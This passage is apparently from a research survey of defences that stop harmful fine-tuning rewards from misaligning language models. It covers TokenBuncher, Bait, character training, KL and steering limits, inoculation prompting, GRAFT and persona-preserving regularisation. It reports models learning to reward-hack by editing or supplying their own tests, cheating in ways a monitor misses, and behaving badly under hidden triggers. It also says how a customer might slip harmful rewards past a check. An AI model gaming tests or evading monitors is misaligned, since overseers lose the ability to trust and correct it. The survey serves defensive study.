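Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the KL-penalised objective J is at most

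‖∇J‖ ≤ C√H̄

where H̄ is the model's average entropy on the training prompts. The constant C depends on the largest possible reward, the KL penalty and how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

The proof starts from the scores, or logits, that the model converts into probabilities. The gradient with respect to these scores is the average of A(y)(e_y − π), where A(y) is the reward minus the KL penalty, π is the vector of answer probabilities, and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the sampled answer y and 0 elsewhere. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this average is at most the largest |A| times √(1 − Σπ(y)²). The quantity under the root is the chance that two independently sampled answers differ, and it never exceeds the entropy.

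In the earlier example with 1% harmful answers, the entropy is 0.056 if all refusals are identical. If the harmful share were one in a million, the entropy would be about 0.000015 and the bound about 60 times smaller. About one in 125,000 groups of eight answers would then contain a harmful one, so GRPO would almost never have a harmful answer to reinforce.

The bound doesn't depend on whether the usual answer is safe. A model that always complied with harmful requests would also have zero entropy, so the method relies on the model already refusing most of them. The bound also doesn't apply to supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate supplied text. If the model assigns a very low probability to a harmful text, the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the scores has a length of about √2, close to its maximum. Supervised training can therefore teach answers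 the model would almost never produce by itself.

### How TokenBuncher trains the model

Feng and colleagues first tried minimising entropy directly, as a loss on a set of harmful requests. After harmful training, the 7B model's StrongREJECT score was 42.49%, which was better than 78.59% but still high. The model had continued to give varied answers to some new requests, and training with the harmful reward could select among them.

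TokenBuncher uses entropy as a reward instead. For each harmful request, the model generates four answers, and each answer's reward is the negative of its average entropy per token. GRPO then makes the most confident answers more likely. On ordinary prompts, the reward is the negative of the KL divergence from the original model, which discourages changes in everyday behaviour. The defender used 10,000 harmful requests and 800 ordinary prompts, and did not need any harmful answers.

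Low entropy alone leaves a weakness. Even when the first word of a refusal has almost all the probability, words that begin a harmful answer may still rank highest among the rest. If later training weakens the refusal, those words quickly become the most likely.

A second training stage, the Token Noiser, removes this ranking. At each position in the answer, it sets a target of 99% for the preferred token and divides the remaining 1% at random among all the others. The random shares change at every training step, so no token gets a larger share than another on average. In normal use, the preferred token still dominates and the model refuses coherently. If someone trains the model not to refuse, much of the probability goes to unrelated tokens and the output becomes incoherent.

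The noise raises entropy slightly, so it works against the entropy reward. Feng and colleagues therefore spend the first eighth of training on the entropy reward and then alternate between the two steps.

Without the noise, TokenBuncher still kept the StrongREJECT score to 2.24% against a plain harmful reward, so low entropy provided most of the protection. But when the attacker also rewarded varied answers, the score was 71.88% without the noise and 1.60% with it.

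The noise also limits what a successful attacker would gain. After harmful training, the model without the noise correctly answered 46.67% of openly malicious questions about hazardous knowledge, compared with 7.96% for the full method. The damage extended to general ability, and the full method's GSM8K score fell from 87.6% to 68.8%. A customer who supplied a harmful reward by mistake could therefore get back a less capable model.

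### Costs and weak cases

The reported drawbacks for customers with harmless tasks are small. The 7B model's compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell from 98.4% to 96.0%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 57.2% to 56.1%. In a separate test, a smaller protected model learned mathematics from rewards about as well as an unprotected one. The protected model also remained resistant after ordinary preference training with DPO.

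Longer training, larger groups and more random sampling left harmful scores at about 3% or lower. The defence was weakest when the model was trained on harmful requests very different from the defender's, which led to harmful scores of 14.06% on StrongREJECT and 13.50% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Adding a tenth of the new requests to the defender's data brought both scores to 0.5% or less. But that only shows that the defence works on the kinds of request it has covered, and an attacker can look for others.

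With TokenBuncher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had harmful scores of about 12% both before and after harmful training. The defence stopped the training from making the model worse but had not made it fully safe beforehand. The entropy reward may be part of the reason, since it favours confident answers whether or not they are refusals.

Starting with supervised training can also bring back some harmful behaviour, although in Feng and colleagues' tests the model also lost general ability. Adding SEAM's self-destructive term made it lose more. Feng and colleagues conclude that defences against imitation are still imperfect and that TokenBuncher is not a complete solution.

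### Independent tests

No one appears to have independently tested TokenBuncher yet. Independent tests of older defences give reason for caution, although they cover only supervised fine-tuning and attacks on a model's internal representations.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested seven alignment-stage defences, including Booster, on three models with about 8 billion parameters. They searched for the most effective settings for each attack and rejected those that reduced the model's general ability by more than 10%. Their harm score, from 0 to 1, reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, so it is not comparable with the percentages above. On two of the models, Booster's average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the score with no defence. SDD, a collapse trap like CTRAP, did no better.

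Tuning Booster's settings against a weaker attack helped Qwen3-8B much more than Llama-3-8B. Both models had a harm score of 0.56 after the attack with the default settings, and tuning lowered it to 0.07 for Qwen and 0.41 for Llama. Against the full-strength attack, scores were at least 0.82 with either the default or the tuned settings. Booster can therefore help against a small amount of harmful data, but not against someone determined to remove the safeguards.

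Other evidence on Booster is consistent with this. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports an average harmful score of 62.33 with Booster and 70.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. Akram and colleagues found that a model with Booster still refused half of the harmful requests after an attack, but they used only ten prompts and one run. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says that Booster needs careful tuning and that researchers have not systematically tested it on harmful data that differs from the data used to build it.

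### Checking a customer's reward

A provider that sells training but keeps the weights can also examine the customer's reward while the job runs. In *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), the provider mixes answers from a deliberately harmful model with answers from the model in training, and sends the group unlabelled to the customer's reward function. If the harmful answers receive an average reward at least as high as the others, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in that group, so that training discourages what the customer's function was encouraging. The provider leaves the planted answers out of the update, so the model does not learn from them directly.

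Across three ordinary tasks with some harmful training mixed in, Bait reduced the average harm score given by a judge model from 49.7 to 14.5, while task accuracy stayed at about 68%. The main experiments compare it only with no defence. A customer could try to avoid detection by giving low rewards to answers that look planted. In the tests, this hid some harmful rewards from the check, but it also penalised some of the model's own harmful answers, which disrupted the attack.

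## Limiting what a training run can teach when its reward is wrong

When the reward is faulty, a developer can still limit what the model learns by teaching it good behaviour before the training, restricting the updates during it, or removing part of the model afterwards. Teaching good behaviour first is the simplest option, but it may only delay harmful learning. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where they rewarded a model for breaking rules it had just learned.

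### Good training beforehand

Khursheed and colleagues worked with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. They wrote constitutions for it, each with five rules such as avoiding serious harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about an assistant that follows the rules, then trained it to imitate answers that gpt-oss-20b had given with the constitution in its prompt. Finally, they used GRPO to reward answers that a judge model rated as helpful and consistent with the constitution.

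The researchers then used GRPO to reward the opposite behavior, full answers to harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. The table gives the share of 313 new requests, rewritten the same way, that received a seriously harmful answer.

| Model | Reward on the other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
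| Character-trained | Helpfulness | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained | Following the constitution | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Continuing to reward the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the six runs in the last row still averaged 65% at the end.

The rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay. A model that went through the same character training without that rule reached 59% after 60 steps, about the same as the others. It had also started with a harmful rate below 1%. This low starting rate may have caused the delay, because it gave GRPO fewer harmful answers to reinforce. If the starting rates applied to every sampled answer, a group of 16 answers would include at least one harmful answer 74% of the time for the original model, but at most 20% of the time for a character-trained model.

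The character-trained models retained their rules after the harmful training. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon, compared with 34% of the original model's harmful answers. Putting the constitution back into the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 runs tested, but most of the damage remained. The models still refused nearly all the plain versions of the requests, so a test using ordinary harmful requests would have missed the change.

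A second experiment used coding tasks whose tests a model could pass by cheating. On one set of impossible tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Filling about a quarter of each training step with questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating. On written tasks unlike the training tasks, however, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model, so character training kept some of its effect outside the behaviour that the reward favoured.

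These results come from a single 20-billion-parameter model, and the researchers made the harmful reward unusually direct. They do not show how quickly a larger model would change under a reward with occasional errors.

### Five limits on the update

A developer can also restrict how training changes the model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared five ways of doing so:

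- A KL penalty, here added to the supervised loss, discourages drift from the original model.
- A feature-space penalty called LDIFS adds λ‖x − x₀‖². Here x is a vector of the model's internal activations and x₀ is the same vector for the original model.
- Preventive steering adds a vector e for an unwanted trait to the activations during training, turning h into h + αe. The developer calculates e from the difference between activations under an "evil" prompt and a "helpful" one, and stops adding it after training. Since the vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
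- Inoculation prompting uses words for the same purpose. The training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes that prompt before deployment.
- Mixing in safe data gives the model ordinary good examples alongside the risky ones. The best version chose examples that deliberately misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did, then left out refusals.

The main experiments used supervised training, not rewards. They tested for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful answers in one area makes it behave badly in others. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four datasets: insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results across them.

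| Limit | Misaligned answers on unrelated questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random safe data, 5% | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe data, 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected safe data, partly because the model still learns what the customer's dataset teaches. They count continued misalignment on the trained subject as a success, since they want to stop it from spreading without blocking customisation. A developer with unsafe feedback usually wants to prevent misalignment on the trained subject too. The recommended method did not reduce it, and only the KL penalty and steering reduced it substantially.

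The ranking also depended on model size. Inoculation prompting worked much better on the 32-billion-parameter version, where it cut misalignment on unrelated questions from 30.3% to 4.5%.

The KL penalty could also prevent useful learning. On algebra problems with the meanings of the operators swapped, the 7B model reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary training but stayed at 1% or below with the penalty. The penalty does not prevent learning on every unfamiliar task, however, since it slightly improved the score on questions in Faroese.

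### What the small reward test measured

Kaczér and colleagues ran one experiment with GRPO, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 examples and rewarding correct answers to school mathematics problems. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| GRPO without a limit | 90.66% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.66% |
| GRPO with 5% safe data | 91.30% |
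| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 91.00% |
| GRPO with weak steering, α = 1 | 66.00% |
| GRPO with strong steering, α = 5 | 38.33% |

This experiment measured only whether the model could still learn something useful under the limits. The reward was sound, and the researchers did not test the model for misalignment afterwards, so the experiment provides no evidence that any of the limits would stop a harmful reward from misaligning a model.

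Good results from supervised training may not carry over to GRPO. Preventive steering was among the best methods in supervised training, but under GRPO it eliminated the gain or left the model worse than before. This may be because steering worsens the answers that the model generates and then trains on. The differences between the KL penalty, safe data and inoculation prompting may be too small to rank them on a test of 100 problems.

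### Inoculation prompting with a faulty reward

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of a prompt for reinforcement learning. It tells the model that the training environment may have loopholes and asks the model to exploit them to help the developers find them. Exploiting the reward then counts as following instructions, and developers hope the model will stop exploiting it once the instruction is removed.

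The training prompt can also become a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. Africa and Holmes trained Qwen3.6-27B on reckless sports advice using a version of the method that mixed in clean examples. When they gave the finished model the training instruction or something close to it, 32% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They reduced this to 0.1% by replacing the English instruction with a new token, training it to represent the unwanted trait, and deleting it before deployment. The new token worked less well for other traits and failed for sycophancy and harassment. This technique also hides the behaviour instead of removing it, and an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of it in two of the three models tested.

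*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation prompting in a setting that rewards cheating. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can edit the test that checks its answer. Inoculation prompting and penalties for cheating both kept the cheating rate below 20%, and penalties preserved more of the model's legitimate performance. But applying the penalties required knowing which answers involved cheating, and real monitors miss some cases.

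### GRAFT: confining bad updates to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same number game with a monitor that can detect only one kind of cheating. If training penalises detected cheating, undetected cheating becomes the easier way to earn a high reward. The paper's method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parameters to update.

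GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons, or adapters, to every layer. A layer's feed-forward output changes from MLP(x) to

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

The retain adapter, g_R, is meant to learn the intended task, and the forget adapter, g_F, is meant to absorb the cheating. Both start with no effect on the output. Training then works as follows:

1. The model answers the training prompts with both adapters switched on, and the faulty reward scores the answers.
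2. The monitor flags the answers that it recognises as cheating.
3. Each unflagged answer updates both adapters. Each flagged answer updates only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
4. Alongside this, the developer trains the retain adapter by itself on an "anchor" task, ideally one that offers no way to cheat.
5. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter and deploys the model with the retain adapter alone.

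The doubling in step 3 keeps the overall pressure towards detected cheating about the same. Without it, training would reinforce detected cheating less than undetected cheating, and the monitor would again act like a penalty.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates the average reward. Suppose two flagged answers each get a reward of 1, and two unflagged answers get 1 and 0. The average of all four is 0.75, so the unflagged answers would score +0.25 and −0.75 before GRPO rescales them. The retain adapter would then mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT leaves out the flagged answers, so the average becomes 0.5 and the scores become +0.5 and −0.5.

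### How well GRAFT worked

The main test used Qwen3-8B, which initially cheated on 4.7% of prompts. With no intervention, it learned to cheat on most of them. A reward penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model cheated in a way the monitor missed on about 26% of prompts.

With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of prompts while both adapters were active. Removing the forget adapter cut this to 1.6%. In a version of the game that offered no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Training both adapters on every answer and then removing one left the cheating rate at about 22%, so the low rate depended on the monitor's decisions.

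GRAFT did not train the retain adapter to avoid undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest that undetected cheating did not appear because the full model was already earning a high reward from detectable cheating and had little to gain from finding another kind. In other experiments, where both kinds appeared during training, the forget adapter may have learned features common to both, though the evidence for this is weaker.

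In six simple tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, models trained with GRAFT cheated less than models trained with penalties, even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable cases. But GRAFT did not always work. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable forms of cheating in an addition task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. In a sorting task, the full model cheated on every prompt, so the retain adapter had no honest answers to learn from.

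Leaving out the anchor task made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B, but it reduced performance almost to zero in two of the simple tasks. A developer may struggle to find a related task without loopholes to use as the anchor.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. They ran each method only once, and most methods gave similar results without the prompt.

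Africa and Holmes independently tested GRAFT in supervised training on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. It generally suppressed unwanted traits better than inoculation did, but it sometimes greatly weakened useful skills. On a coding task, Gemma-4-31B wrote correct code 32% of the time after GRAFT and 63% of the time after Africa and Holmes's own method. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed.

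The reinforcement learning tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks with a single answer. They also used simple rule-based monitors with deliberately designed blind spots, in settings where the researchers knew that penalties would fail. The unwanted behaviour was reward hacking rather than compliance with dangerous requests, so GRAFT remains untested against feedback that rewards harmful advice.

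### Preserving the model's default behaviour

Another approach needs no monitor. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's default persona, the one it adopts without a system prompt, influences its behaviour under other prompts. They fine-tuned 120 models and found that behaviour learned under a prompt close to this default tended to spread more. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between the prompt's distance from the default and how confined the behaviour stayed was 0.72.

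Their method, persona-preserving regularisation, adds a KL penalty only for the default setting. The model trains on the reward under one system prompt, and the loss becomes

L_RL(training prompt) + w · KL(π ‖ π_ref | no system prompt)

Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this version lets the model change under the training prompt, provided that it behaves much as before without one.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where a model could earn full reward by supplying its own test, whether or not its solution worked. The table gives results under the "expert programmer" prompt, which they used for every method except inoculation prompting.

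| Method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO without a limit | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Across four test prompts, including one that forbade cheating, unrestricted GRPO produced hacking rates of 42% to 55%. The new penalty kept the rates at 0.2% or below. With inoculation prompting, they were 23% to 45% and varied widely between runs. The ordinary KL penalty prevented hacking just as well as the new one, but it substantially reduced the improvement in accuracy.

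The new penalty's weight is fixed, unlike the adaptive λ in Safe RLHF, but it did not need precise tuning. A weight one-fifth of the main setting still kept the hacking rate below 1% under these prompts. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

It is less clear why hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty does not directly apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the model less likely to discover the loophole, so the reward has nothing to reinforce. The untrained model never used the loophole in their tests, which fits this explanation. TokenBuncher relies on a similar effect when it makes refusals nearly uniform. A model that already gives some harmful answers, as gpt-oss-20b did for 8% of rewritten requests, might be harder to protect.

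The supervised experiments support this caution. When the training data demonstrated reward hacking, the penalty reduced Qwen3-4B's hacking rate from 69.5% to 10.7% under other prompts, but the rate under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 74.2%. In another test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger. The penalty cut misbehaviour without the trigger to below 5% but left it at about 60% or more with the trigger. A developer who tested only the default behaviour could therefore miss harmful behaviour that appears only under certain prompts, and judge the model safe.

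The method also depends on using different prompts for training and for the penalty. If the model trains without a system prompt, the penalty becomes an ordinary KL penalty.
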